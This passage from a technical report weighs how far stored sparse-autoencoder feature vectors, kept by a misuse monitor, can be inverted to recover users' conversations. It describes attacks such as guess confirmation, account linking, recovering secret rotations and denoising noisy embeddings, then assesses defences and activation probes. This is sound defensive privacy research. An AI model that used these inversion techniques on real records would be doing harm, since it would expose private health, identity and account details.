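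Pooling a session similarly records which features were active but not at which tokens, so by analogy it should make the original text much harder to rebuild. But SSIM compares images pixel by pixel, so it mostly measures whether the attacker knows where things are. An attacker could know that a picture contains a dog and a beach and still score poorly. Hoefler and colleagues don't report whether the counts alone identified people. Their network also had only 128 detectors at that layer, while an SAE has tens of thousands of features.

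These tests all measure visual and biometric leakage from ordinary activations, so it is an inference that the positions of active SAE features reveal text in the same way.

### Evidence from language models

The nearest test on text involves a different kind of sparse pattern, the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text from the list of chosen experts alone, without the activations or the model's score for each expert. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and chooses four of 32 experts in each.

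A small network that decoded each token separately got 63.1 per cent right. A larger one, trained on 100 million tokens of web text, read the choices for 32 consecutive tokens together and got 91.2 per cent right. The larger network did better because the choices for neighbouring tokens and ordinary knowledge of English help settle doubtful cases.

Knowing which positions are active, without their values, can therefore be enough to recover text from a language model. SAE features differ from experts, but an SAE's list for one token can hold more information, since it picks perhaps 64 features out of tens of thousands. The most important difference from a session vector is that Nuriyev and Kulp had a separate record for each token. They didn't test pooled records or measure how accuracy changes over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

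Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) report one result in *SPARLEAK* from a record that adds up many tokens. They studied sparse attention, in which a model saves time by looking back at only the most relevant earlier tokens. Their attacker runs a program on the same graphics processor as the victim's model and times its own memory accesses. Delays reveal which blocks of its cache the model has just read, and therefore roughly which earlier tokens it looked back at.

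The method relies on a fixed, public system prompt that precedes every customer's question. The attacker learns which parts of this prompt the model uses when it processes the question and writes the answer. They train classifiers on their own questions, then apply them to the victim's.

While the model writes, the attacker gets a separate pattern for each token of the answer. In one example, even "health" and "healthy" gave distinguishable patterns. On average, the attack recovered 87.3 per cent of the answers' tokens. While the model reads the question, the attacker gets only a running total for the whole question, but could still infer facts about it with an average success rate of 90.9 per cent. On LLaMA3-8B, the attack picked the right illness out of 60 between 84 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of sparse attention.

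The running total pools the question's tokens, yet it preserved information about the illness. But several things made the attack easier than reading a session vector. Chen and colleagues generated the medical questions from templates, so the questions were probably more uniform than real ones. The attacker chose each answer token from a limited set collected beforehand rather than from the full vocabulary. The patterns also covered many layers and attention heads separately, whereas the proposed session vector uses one layer.

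Chen and colleagues also tested replacing some of the selected tokens with random ones. Replacing 30 per cent on LLaMA3-8B lowered the combined success rate from 90 to 73 per cent, but also sharply reduced the quality of the answers. A provider avoids this loss of quality by distorting only the stored copy.

### Reading a fact from a feature

An attacker who steals a vector and has the feature labels can learn many sensitive facts without recovering text or training a classifier, because they can read the vector just as a monitor would. For example, if a feature labelled "cancer treatment" reaches a high value in a session, the attacker can infer that the session probably involved cancer treatment.

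How much this tells the thief depends on how reliable the feature is and how common the topic is. Suppose one session in 200 concerns cancer treatment, and the feature is active in 90 per cent of those sessions and in 1 per cent of all others. Then

$$\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.01} \approx 0.31$$

Seeing the active feature raises the probability that a person discussed cancer treatment from 0.5 to 31 per cent, so the vector does not hide that fact under the earlier definition. But more than two thirds of the people whose vectors contain the active feature never discussed cancer treatment. A thief who acted on the vectors alone, for example by telling an employer, would harm those people too.

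A reader of the pooled vector also can't tell whose illness it was. Features for epilepsy, a person's name and an insurance claim may all be active because one patient is making a claim, or because a clerk handled several unrelated documents in one session. The account identifier can resolve some of this ambiguity. If the account belongs to one person who asks about the same illness every week, that person or someone close to them probably has it.

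Goodfire and Rakuten's probes for personal data are evidence that features carry specific kinds of information. The probes detect whether each token in a message belongs to a name, an address, a phone number or an email address. Their F1 score was 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when the developers prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. Features can evidently contain information that prompting the model doesn't reliably extract.

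An attacker could build similar probes without access to any customer's text. Goodfire trained on invented messages because the real ones were too sensitive, and the SAE probes generalized better to real messages than probes on raw activations did. The probes detect that a name is present but not which name it is. An attacker who applied them to a pooled vector could learn at most that a phone number appeared somewhere in the session.

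Even if SAE features are not real concepts, that gives little protection against an attacker. In the synthetic test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE found only 9 per cent of the true features. On real activations, the paper compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. Classifiers using only a few features scored 0.72 on the fully trained SAEs and 0.69 on the constrained versions. So an attacker with some labelled examples can still learn which combinations of features go with a given fact, even if the features' own labels are wrong.

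An embedding may reveal a fact that its encoder was never meant to capture. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, found that a handful of labelled sentence embeddings was enough to train a model that identified a text's author, even though the embeddings came from models trained for other purposes. An attacker who can recognise an author can also link that author's texts.

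### Confirming a name in a form letter

Guess confirmation works best when the attacker knows nearly all the text. Suppose a clinic uses a chat model to polish a standard appointment letter in which only the patient's name changes. An attacker has stolen the clinic's stored vectors and also has a copy of the letter, the encoder and a list of 5,000 local residents. The attacker puts each name into the letter, encodes all 5,000 versions and looks for one that matches a stored vector. If the letter is 200 tokens long, the model has to process about a million tokens, which is a small job for a single graphics processor.

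The name also affects the activations of later words, so it can slightly change the maximum of features unrelated to names. The next table shows three of these maxima, with invented values.

| Letter | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Distance from the stored vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored vector | 6.1 | 3.4 | 0 | |
| Lindqvist | 6.1 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lindgren | 6.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| García | 6.1 | 0 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

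With the values, the thief can see that the letter was to Lindqvist. If the provider had kept only which features were active, Lindqvist and Lindgren would both match, and only García would be ruled out. If each wrong name has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the binarised vector, about five wrong names from the list will remain alongside the right one. A list of six names is already a serious disclosure if each would be a cancer patient, and other knowledge may narrow it further.

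Real sessions usually contain other text. If the letter came first, later text can't change its activations and can only raise the maxima. Suppose the later text raised the stored values to 6.8, 3.4 and 0.9. García is still impossible, because her letter would have raised feature 3 to at least 2.8. Lindqvist and Lindgren both remain possible, but the exact match on feature 2 favours Lindqvist, especially if the provider stores several decimal places. With hundreds of features to compare, a few exact matches could be enough to identify the name.

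If the letter came later in the session, the earlier text would change its activations, and the thief would have to look for approximate matches. Mean-pooling also makes the comparison harder, because the other text in the session shifts every average, and the thief would need to know or guess that text.

The success rate of guess confirmation on a pooled feature vector would depend on how much a name changes the stored values. A provider could measure this by encoding its customers' common templates with different names.

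### Linking sessions and accounts

Account identifiers already link sessions from the same account. Linking sessions by their vectors is a separate risk when those identifiers are missing or one person uses several accounts. For example, someone might have a work account and use an anonymous one to ask how to report their employer. If the vectors from both accounts leak, the employer may be able to link the two accounts.

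Recurring topics can suggest that two accounts have the same owner. Few people regularly ask about both sheep farming and Portuguese tax law, for example, so two accounts that do may well belong to one person. Writing style is another clue, since a feature that responds to misplaced commas or British spelling can be active whatever the topic.

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an essay on gwern.net, proposes a way to separate the two. It treats a text's SAE features as a fingerprint. Given several texts by one author on different topics, it suggests keeping the features active in most of them, or averaging them all, and calls the result the author's persona. It also suggests comparing personas between authors and over time for the same author, but reports no measurements.

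Averaging session vectors helps an attacker link accounts. Each vector can be treated as a constant part due to the author plus a varying part due to the topic. If the varying parts are independent, averaging $n$ sessions shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 sessions from each account, the variation due to topic falls to a tenth, while the constant part stays the same. Two accounts may therefore be easy to link even when no single pair of their sessions is easy to link. In practice, people return to the same topics, so the varying part shrinks more slowly, but recurring topics also help to identify them.

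Companies may be easier to link than individuals because many start every session with the same system prompt. If the provider pools the prompt with the conversation, the prompt's features appear in every vector from that company, whichever account it uses. The provider can exclude the prompt's tokens from the pool, but later activations still depend on the prompt and may retain traces of it.

Hoefler and colleagues' face tests measure linkage, since each one matched the reconstruction of one photograph to a different photograph of the same person. They show that a sparse pattern can preserve identity even after losing most of the fine detail. Song and Raghunathan's authorship result shows that text embeddings can too. Neither result gives a linkage rate for pooled SAE features, and a thief searching 100,000 accounts would face many more wrong candidates than the 211 in the face tests.

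An encoder that lets the monitor follow an attacker from one account to another can also help a thief to recognise ordinary customers.

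## Methods for making the vector harder to invert

Before storing a session vector, a provider can shrink it, scramble it, add noise to it, or change the encoder to leave some information out. If the vector is scrambled with a secret key, anyone who has the key, including the provider, can still recover all the information in it. Discarding information or adding noise also protects the customer from the provider, but the monitor can't use the lost information either.

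### Keeping only a few scores

The provider runs a fixed set of probes on the session's features, rounds the scores and deletes the features. Twenty probes with yes-or-no outputs leave a record of 20 bits.

Such a record comes with a firm guarantee. A record of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values, so on average it can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the text by at most $2^b$:

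$$\Pr(\text{right guess with the record}) \le 2^b \times \Pr(\text{right guess without it})$$

Suppose, as before, that the attacker knows a company's template and lacks only a random ten-digit account number. Their chance of guessing it is 1 in 10 billion. If the provider stores one bit for each of 20 scores, those bits can raise the chance to at most about 1 in 9,500. The real chance is probably far lower, because misuse scores hardly depend on digits. The 1 in 9,500 limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power or is the provider. It disappears if the provider stores 8 bits per score, because 160 bits are more than enough to specify the number.

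The limit also applies to each record separately. If the provider stores 20 flags for every 128 tokens, it stores nearly 1,600 bits for a 10,000-token session.

Limiting the number of bits protects the wording of a text much better than it protects a yes-or-no fact about the text, because a thief can still read the flags.

A shortlist of features with precise values is a weaker version of this method. Hoefler and colleagues tested something similar on images by always sending the activation's values from the same positions. The positions then carried no information about the image, but the values still did. The image classifier never reached a usable accuracy on this input, so a record can be nearly useless for its intended task and still leak information about the input.

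### Dropping order and values

If the provider max-pools the features of all tokens and then binarises the result, it stores only an unordered set of perhaps 2,000 features.

The only guarantee is that nobody can distinguish two sessions with the same set, and the earlier bit count suggests that few sensible texts share the same set. An attacker can still read the features, confirm guesses or train a translator.

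In the image tests, dropping the values made the reconstructions only slightly worse, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on the small pictures, 3.7 on the larger ones and 11 on the faces. Binarising a session vector does make it harder to tell Lindqvist's letter from Lindgren's, but it may harm the monitor's accuracy more than it helps the customer's privacy.

Changing the order of the positions had a larger effect. When Hoefler and colleagues shuffled blocks of positions separately for each face, the face-recognition program ranked the right person first for 1.1 per cent of reconstructions, down from 24.5 per cent. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 63 to 50.8 per cent. The reconstructions still revealed some identity, since the right person was among the top five 12 per cent of the time, about five times the chance rate. On the small pictures of everyday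 things, however, the same shuffling cut accuracy from 49.8 to 18.6 per cent. The accuracy a monitor loses through shuffling therefore depends on what it is used to detect.

### Random projection

A random projection multiplies the pooled vector $v$, which has $m = 65{,}536$ entries, by a matrix $A$ of random numbers with $d$ rows:

$$y = A v$$

The provider stores the $d$ numbers in $y$, each of which is a random mixture of all the features. If $d$ is 1,024, the distance between two vectors typically changes by only about 2 per cent. The monitor can therefore still search for similar sessions, but this does not show that $y$ is hard to invert.

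Normally, nobody can solve for 65,536 unknowns with fewer equations than unknowns. But most entries of $v$ are zero, and compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, uses this to recover the rest. An attacker who knows $A$ looks for the vector $u$ that satisfies $Au = y$ and has the smallest total $\sum_j |u_j|$. This total favours vectors with many zeros, and for a vector with $k$ active entries, the search finds the right one from a number of measurements on the order of

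$$k \log \frac{m}{k} = 2{,}000 \times \ln \frac{65{,}536}{2{,}000} \approx 7{,}000$$

"On the order of" leaves out a constant, which is typically about 2 for this method, so the attacker would need roughly 14,000 measurements. A projection to 20,000 numbers would therefore probably protect nothing, even though it would cut the vector to less than a third of its original length.

Projecting the vector to 4,096 numbers should defeat this search, though those numbers still determine the vector, at least in exact arithmetic. Two vectors with 2,000 active features each can differ in at most 4,000 places, and a random matrix with 4,096 rows maps no such difference to zero. The projection therefore protects the vector only by making the search difficult, and the search is easier for an attacker who knows which features tend to occur together. Storing only the sign of each number may not be enough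 either. Hoefler and colleagues point to one-bit compressed sensing, a set of methods that recover sparse signals from signs alone.

With $d = 1{,}024$ numbers, an attacker who knows $A$ can estimate any one feature with a typical error of $\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$. If 2,000 features have values around 1, the length $\|v\|$ is about 45 and the error is about 1.4, so a feature with a value of 1 can't be distinguished from noise. A feature with a value of 6 stands out, although chance alone will produce perhaps one estimate that high among 65,536 features. The monitor has the same error when it estimates a single feature. Both the attacker and the monitor can still encode a suspected document and look for a close match.

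#### Keeping the projection secret

An attacker who doesn't know $A$ can't set up these equations. The provider could therefore generate $A$ from a secret key, or apply a secret rotation, which changes every number but preserves all lengths and distances exactly. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proposes a similar rotation for a model's hidden states. The server receives only the rotated states and doesn't know the rotation, so it can't compare them directly with the public table of token embeddings. The paper notes that this does not rule out attacks that first work out the rotation.

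Such attacks need some vectors in both forms, before and after the rotation. In two dimensions, one pair is enough if mirror images are ruled out. For example, if (1, 0) has become (0, 1), the rotation was a quarter turn. In higher dimensions, the attacker puts the known original vectors into the columns of a matrix $P$ and their stored versions into $Q$, and looks for the rotation $R$ that brings $RP$ closest to $Q$. This orthogonal Procrustes problem has an exact solution. A standard routine factors $QP^\top$ into $U \Sigma W^\top$, where $U$ and $W$ are rotations or reflections and $\Sigma$ only stretches, which gives $R = UW^\top$. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) concludes that keeping such a transformation secret does not by itself stop anyone from learning it.

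In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) measured how many pairs the attack needs, using text embeddings reduced to 192 numbers. The last column shows how often the attacker could pick out the right document from 10,000.

| Known pairs | Average cosine with the true vector | Right document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.377 | 72.2% |
| 100 | 0.621 | 100% |
| 192 | 1.000 | 100% |

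The attacker can identify documents long before recovering the whole rotation. In a second test, the attacker had a collection of 100,500 paragraphs that included the private ones. With 100 pairs, they found the exact paragraph behind a vector 99.8 per cent of the time. When the collection didn't include the private paragraphs, the closest match shared hardly any words with the original, so this attack can find a text in the collection but can't reconstruct one that is missing from it.

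A projection from 65,536 features has many more unknown entries than a 192-dimensional rotation, so learning all of it would take more pairs. But an attacker may not need all of it, and a thief who has been a customer can collect pairs by using the service if all customers share the same key.

Separate keys would limit what each pair reveals. Kurilenko's own scheme, SHARD, divides the stored vectors into groups and rotates part of each vector with its group's key. Each key is harder to learn if the attacker's pairs are spread over many groups. When the pairs were concentrated in one group, 32 to 36 were enough to identify many records, even though the rotated part had 288 dimensions. In a small test with news texts, Vec2Text's F1 score fell from 66.5 to 24.2 when the attacker didn't know the key, but rose to about 45 when the attacker had eight pairs. Most of this recovery was possible from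 the unrotated part of the vector.

Old records can still be matched to new ones after the key changes. A rotation preserves each vector's length, and Kurilenko matched 99.6 per cent of 10,000 records across two sets of keys by length alone. Scaling every vector to the same length would prevent this, but the pattern of similarities within a group was also enough to match 99.9 per cent of records, or roughly 30 per cent when only half of the documents appeared in both versions. By the biometric standard described earlier, such records are linkable and not properly renewable.

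### Keyed hashing of feature identities

The provider can also hide which features are active by storing each session as a set of codes. The code for active feature number $j$ is $H(K, j)$, where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $K$ is a secret key. The key is necessary because an attacker could otherwise hash all 65,536 feature numbers in a fraction of a second and identify the active ones.

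With a good hash function, a thief who lacks the key can't calculate the code for a given feature. Each feature gets the same code in every session, so two sessions that share 1,400 features also share 1,400 codes, which anyone can count. The method is equivalent to the secret renumbering of features described earlier, except that the provider only has to store a short key.

The thief can then use frequency analysis. They run a similar encoder on public conversations, note how often each feature is active, and compare this with how often each code appears. The figures below are invented.

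| Feature | Share of public sessions | Code | Share of stolen sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 31% | 7f2a | 30.8% |
| Legal citation | 12% | b91c | 12.2% |
| Medication | 4.1% | 03de | 4.1% |
| French text | 4.0% | e55f | 4.0% |

The first two codes are easy to identify. With 10,000 stolen sessions, the sampling error on a share of 4 per cent is about 0.2 percentage points, so the thief can't yet tell the last two apart. But French text probably appears alongside Python code more often than medication does, so whichever of the two codes appears more often with 7f2a is likely to be French. Kurilenko cites research on encrypted search in which co-occurrence patterns were enough to reconstruct queries and data. Those attacks targeted search systems, though, and a customer whose sessions differ a lot from public conversations would be harder to analyse.

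The provider could derive a new key for each session from a master key. A thief could then no longer count codes across sessions or otherwise compare sessions. The monitor, which has the master key, could still translate every set back into features, so the provider would in effect be encrypting the list.

#### Letting features share a code

Hashing can also protect the customer from someone who has the key if several features share a code. Suppose the provider hashes 65,536 features into 16,384 codes, an average of four features per code. A session with 2,000 active features then uses about 11.5 per cent of all codes. In the earlier example, seeing the cancer feature active raised the probability that the session was about cancer treatment from 0.5 per cent to 31 per cent. With shared codes, the cancer feature's code would also appear in many other sessions because of the other features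 that share it, so seeing it would raise the probability to only about 4 per cent.

This ambiguity protects single features but protects a whole document much less. If a suspected document has 300 features with different codes, the probability that an unrelated session would contain all 300 codes by chance is about $0.115^{300}$, effectively zero.

#### Hashes that tolerate small differences

*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) studies a way to store face vectors that needs no secret key. When a user enrols, a fuzzy extractor turns the face vector $x$ into a protected value $r$ and a helper value $p$. The system stores both and deletes $x$. When the user returns, the system combines $p$ with a new vector $x'$ and recovers $r$ only if $x'$ is close to $x$.

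The security requirement is that someone who has $r$ and $p$ can't feasibly find any vector close to $x$. This is a better definition of one-way than most in this field, because an approximate vector is usually enough for an inversion attack. Earlier constructions didn't meet the requirement because their helper values revealed something about $x$, and Prabhakar and colleagues' attack on them succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Prabhakar and colleagues propose a replacement with a security proof. The proof assumes that the original vectors are hard enough to guess, which may not be true of sessions based on a standard template.

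A fuzzy extractor would also limit the monitor to checking whether a new session nearly matches an old one. That check could catch a Best-of-N attack, but it couldn't connect the shipping company's three requests.

### Noise and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a definition of how little a record may reveal. A random procedure $M$ that turns a session into a stored vector satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta) if, for any two sessions $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible results,

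$$\Pr(M(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(x') \in S) + \delta$$

With an epsilon of 0.5, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely under one session as under any other, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. An attacker who sees the vector therefore learns very little about which session produced it, regardless of what else they know or what algorithm they invent later.

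The usual way to achieve this for a vector is to add normally distributed noise to every number. If $\Delta$ is the largest possible distance between two vectors, then for an epsilon below 1 a sufficient standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the provider scales every session vector to length 1. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001 require

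$$\sigma = \frac{2 \times \sqrt{2 \ln 125{,}000}}{0.5} \approx 19$$

The formula is cautious. Kurilenko uses an exact equation,

$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It gives a standard deviation of about 14 for the same parameters. Either figure swamps the session. If 2,000 active features share a total length of 1 equally, each has a value of about 0.022, so even the smaller noise is more than 600 times as large.

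#### What averaging restores

Averaging $n$ vectors divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so averaging over a million sessions reduces noise of 14 per number to 0.014. A probe that adds up 100 features related to one topic, using a weight vector of length 1, would score about 0.22 if all the features were active in every session. The provider could estimate the share of its sessions that concern that topic with a typical error of about 6 percentage points.

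But monitoring requires information about individual accounts. Over 100 sessions from one account, the noise shrinks only to 1.4, which is still more than six times a score of 0.22. The guarantee for the account as a whole also weakens with each session. After 100 sessions, epsilon is about 6.7, so some results can be roughly 800 times as likely under one history as under another.

Noise damages the record less if the provider stores only one yes-or-no flag per session, showing whether it involved misuse. With an epsilon of 0.5, the provider can store the true answer 62 per cent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. An account with no misuse in 100 sessions would then have about 38 positive flags, and one with misuse in all of them about 62, with a chance variation of around 5. Both the monitor and anyone who steals the records can tell these two accounts apart. But an attacker who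 spreads an operation over three sessions out of 100 adds less than one positive flag on average, which the monitor can't distinguish from chance variation.

#### Measured results

Kurilenko tested differentially private embeddings on eight combinations of embedder and document collection, with a delta of 0.000001. The tests measured search quality with nDCG@10, which scores how well the ten best results are ranked on a scale from 0 to 1. Without noise, the score was roughly between 0.3 and 0.7. The tests also measured the linkage rate, or how often an attacker could match a noisy vector to the clean vector of the same document among up to 5,000 candidates.

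| Epsilon | Noise per number | nDCG@10 | Linkage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | at most 0.011 | about 0% |
| 512 | 0.072 | 0.017 to 0.062 | 96.2% to 99.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.008 | 0.297 to 0.675 | 99.5% to 100% |

As the noise decreased, linkage became reliable well before search became useful. This makes sense, because an attacker recognising one exact document has an easier task than a search engine finding similar ones. A monitor looking for loosely related sessions would have the harder task. Even at an epsilon of 32,768, which gives no practical privacy guarantee, search quality matched that of SHARD in only three of the eight cases.

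Some embedding providers might instead add a little noise without claiming a formal guarantee. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely affects search but seriously disrupts Vec2Text. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* that this protection fails once the attacker accounts for the noise. If the service adds fresh noise to each embedding, both the stolen vector and the embedding of Vec2Text's latest guess are noisy. As the guesses improve, most of the remaining difference between the two vectors is noise.

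Wang and colleagues therefore train a network to clean the vectors first. The attacker never sees the clean versions, but can use a statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate to calculate, from noisy vectors alone, how far the network's output is from them on average. Vec2Text then compares cleaned vectors with each other.

On 32-token texts and the GTR-base embedder, this raised the F1 score from 58 to 77, compared with 87 without noise. The cleaning removed only 29 per cent of the squared error, so the attack didn't need an accurate copy of the original vector. On a collection of toxic prompts, the kind of text a misuse monitor would store, the score was 88.8 with noise and 89.1 without. When the provider doubled the noise and the attacker didn't retrain, the attack still scored 72 on the main test texts. Kurilenko's equation gives an epsilon of about 21,000 for noise of 0.01.

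*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes SPARSE, a method that identifies which dimensions of an embedding are sensitive for a concept the user wants to hide. It adds more noise to those dimensions to avoid unnecessary noise in the others. A provider could similarly add most of its noise to features for names and illnesses. The provider would need a complete list of what customers consider sensitive, and the method doesn't help when the monitor needs the same features.

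### Training the encoder against an inverter

The provider could instead train an encoder to leave out the wording. It trains two networks together: the encoder $E$, which produces vectors, and an inverter $A$, which tries to reconstruct the text from them. The encoder's goal is

$$\min_E \left[ L_{monitor}(E) - \lambda \min_A L_{inverter}(A, E) \right]$$

Here $L_{monitor}$ is the monitor's error, $L_{inverter}$ is the inverter's error, and $\lambda$ reflects how much the provider values privacy relative to detection. The inverter keeps improving while the encoder learns to produce vectors that lower the monitor's error and raise the inverter's. The method uses no key, so in principle the vectors protect the text from the provider as well.

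The inner minimum is the formula's weak point because it requires the best possible inverter, and the provider can only train the one it has. A real attacker with a larger network, more data or a different method may reconstruct the text with less error than the provider measured. For example, the noise that stopped ordinary Vec2Text failed against Wang and colleagues' version.

The results for face recognition are discouraging. Prabhakar and colleagues summarise recent tests of encoders trained to hold less sensitive information. When these encoders were at least 80 per cent accurate at their own task, existing attacks could still re-identify at least 30 per cent of users. For text, Kurilenko mentions EGuard, which trains an additional network to transform embeddings so that they share less information with the text. Kurilenko lists a trained inverter as the attacker EGuard was designed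 to resist.

A provider that uses this method should have someone else attack the finished encoder using an inverter that was not part of its training. It should repeat the test as attacks improve, although vectors it has already stored keep only the protection they had when it made them.

### Deleting personal-data features

If particular features respond to names, addresses and phone numbers, the provider could set those features to zero before storing the vector. The evidence for this comes from attempts to stop language models from repeating personal data in their answers.

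In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b on the Enron emails. The models then sometimes completed prompts with real people's email addresses. The researchers used probes to find the layer that best distinguished texts with email addresses from those without, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on that layer's activations. They ranked the SAE's features by how strongly they responded to addresses in 1,538 passages. As the model generated text, they either set the top features to zero at the latest token or pushed them in a direction associated with texts that contain no addresses. The best version reduced email address leakage from 5.15 per cent to zero, and the models kept over 99.4 per cent of their performance on other tasks.

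*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions whether such interventions work for the reason given. Researchers usually measure success by how much less probable the personal data becomes in the model's output, but almost any large disturbance of an activation can have that effect. Lee and colleagues therefore compared each selected feature with random directions of the same strength. They tested four types of data (names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses) at three layers in each of three models, for a total of 36 cases.

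By the usual measure, 17 cases looked successful. Only one remained when the selected feature also had to have at least five times the effect of random directions and make the data harder to find among the model's ranked guesses. Requiring only twice the effect left three. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, all 20 random directions from the same SAE suppressed names better than the selected feature did. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, the same feature ranked first for all four types of data.

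The successful case was a feature for names in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing it barely affected the model's other abilities, while interventions on names in two of the failed cases lowered scores on standard tests by 12 to 34 percentage points. So features specific to personal data can exist, but a strong response to such data is not enough to identify them.

Neither study tested stored vectors, and both concern whether a model will produce personal data it memorised in training. The provider's task is easier in one respect, because setting an entry of a stored vector to zero erases its value without disturbing any later layer of the model. But other entries may still reveal the same fact, as in the clinic's letter, where the patient's name also slightly changed features unrelated to names.

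A provider can test whether deleting features removed a kind of information by training a new probe to detect it from the remaining features. If the probe succeeds, the deletion has failed. If it doesn't, the provider should still encode the same template with different names and check whether the vectors differ. Deletion would also remove some of the features a monitor most needs to detect stolen passwords or the collection of personal data.

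### Who can undo each method

*Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that a secret rotation gives little protection once the key leaks. The paper tested 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but left in its files. After these were rotated with a random 768 × 768 matrix, Vec2Text's reconstructions scored 0.073 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the right order. Reversing the rotation raised the score to 0.215, about the same as the 0.207 for embeddings that had never been rotated. An intruder who can read the database can often also read the server's configuration, where the key must be stored for the monitor to use it.

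The paper recommends encrypting the vectors and regularly destroying the old key. Once the key was destroyed, the score was zero. For a session monitor, this reliably enforces a deletion deadline, because destroying the key also makes forgotten copies unreadable. Until that deadline, anyone with the key can read the vectors, and afterwards the monitor can't read them either.

In the table, the provider has already deleted the text and the original vectors but still has the encoder and any keys.

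| Method | Thief with only the database | Thief who also has the encoder or known pairs | Provider with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few yes-or-no flags | Can read the flags if their meaning is known | Can test guesses, but gains at most $b$ bits per record | Same limit |
| Unordered set of features | Can compare sessions, and read features if labels are public | Can confirm guesses and train a translator | Same as the thief |
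| Public random projection | Can compare sessions | Can recover the features if the projection is long enough, and confirm guesses | Same as the thief |
| Secret rotation or projection | Can compare sessions | Can learn the transformation from enough pairs | Can reverse a rotation, or attack the projection as if it were public |
| Keyed hashing, one code per feature | Can compare sessions and use frequency analysis | Can also identify codes from known sessions | Can read all the features |
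| Noise with a small epsilon | Learns very little about one session | Learns very little about one session | Learns very little about one session |
| Light noise | Can often match vectors to known ones | Can clean the vectors and recover much of a short text | Same as the thief |
| Encoder trained against an inverter | Depends on the attack | Resists the attacks tried so far | Same as the thief |
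| Deleted personal-data features | Can read the remaining features if labels are public | May infer the deleted facts from other features | Same as the thief |

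## What can still be detected from the stored vector

Probes on a model's activations can detect harassment, dangerous situations and changes of topic, sometimes about as well as a second model that reads the text. But researchers tested these probes on passages or single conversations, and many of the probes read every token's activation. The results apply to a stored session vector only if the probe can work without the information that pooling and deletion have removed.

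### Probes compared with models that read the text

Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Tillman and Mossing tested GPT-4o on four tasks: finding harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and negative film reviews. As a baseline, they showed GPT-4o the text and asked it a yes-or-no question. With enough training examples, probes on max-pooled SAE features beat this baseline, and by a wide margin on wrong answers. They also generally beat probes on the last token's raw activation. For harassment, a probe using only ten features was still competitive.

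The baseline was fairly weak, since Tillman and Mossing spent little effort on the wording of the question and did not let the model reason before answering. They also report that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation, matches or slightly beats their best methods on harassment and violence. The feature probes generalized unevenly to unfamiliar text. In two of four tests, such as training on English and testing on other languages, they did worse than last-token probes that were about as accurate on familiar text.

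The method that needed the fewest training examples would not work on stored vectors. It adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage and probes the activation at the end of the question. A provider can do this while it still has the text, but asking a new question later would require running the model on the session again.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer or action could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other collections that included medical records and hostile prompts. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, performing about as well as medium-sized models that read the text while using roughly a millionth of the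 computation.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, and the best text-reading model caught 55 per cent.

Their favoured probe learns how much weight to give each token, so nobody could train a new one on vectors that are already pooled. A simpler probe that averages over all tokens did nearly as well, and it needs only the average activation:

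$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t\Big) + c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w \cdot h_t + c)$$

If a probe scores activations linearly, with weights $w$ and constant $c$, its score for the average activation equals the average of its scores for the individual tokens, so the provider could fit $w$ and $c$ long after deleting the token-level activations. However, Tillman and Mossing found that averages of raw activations did much worse than the last token, while McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token did consistently poorly. The studies differ in model, task and scaling, so a provider would have to test pooling methods on its own kind of traffic.

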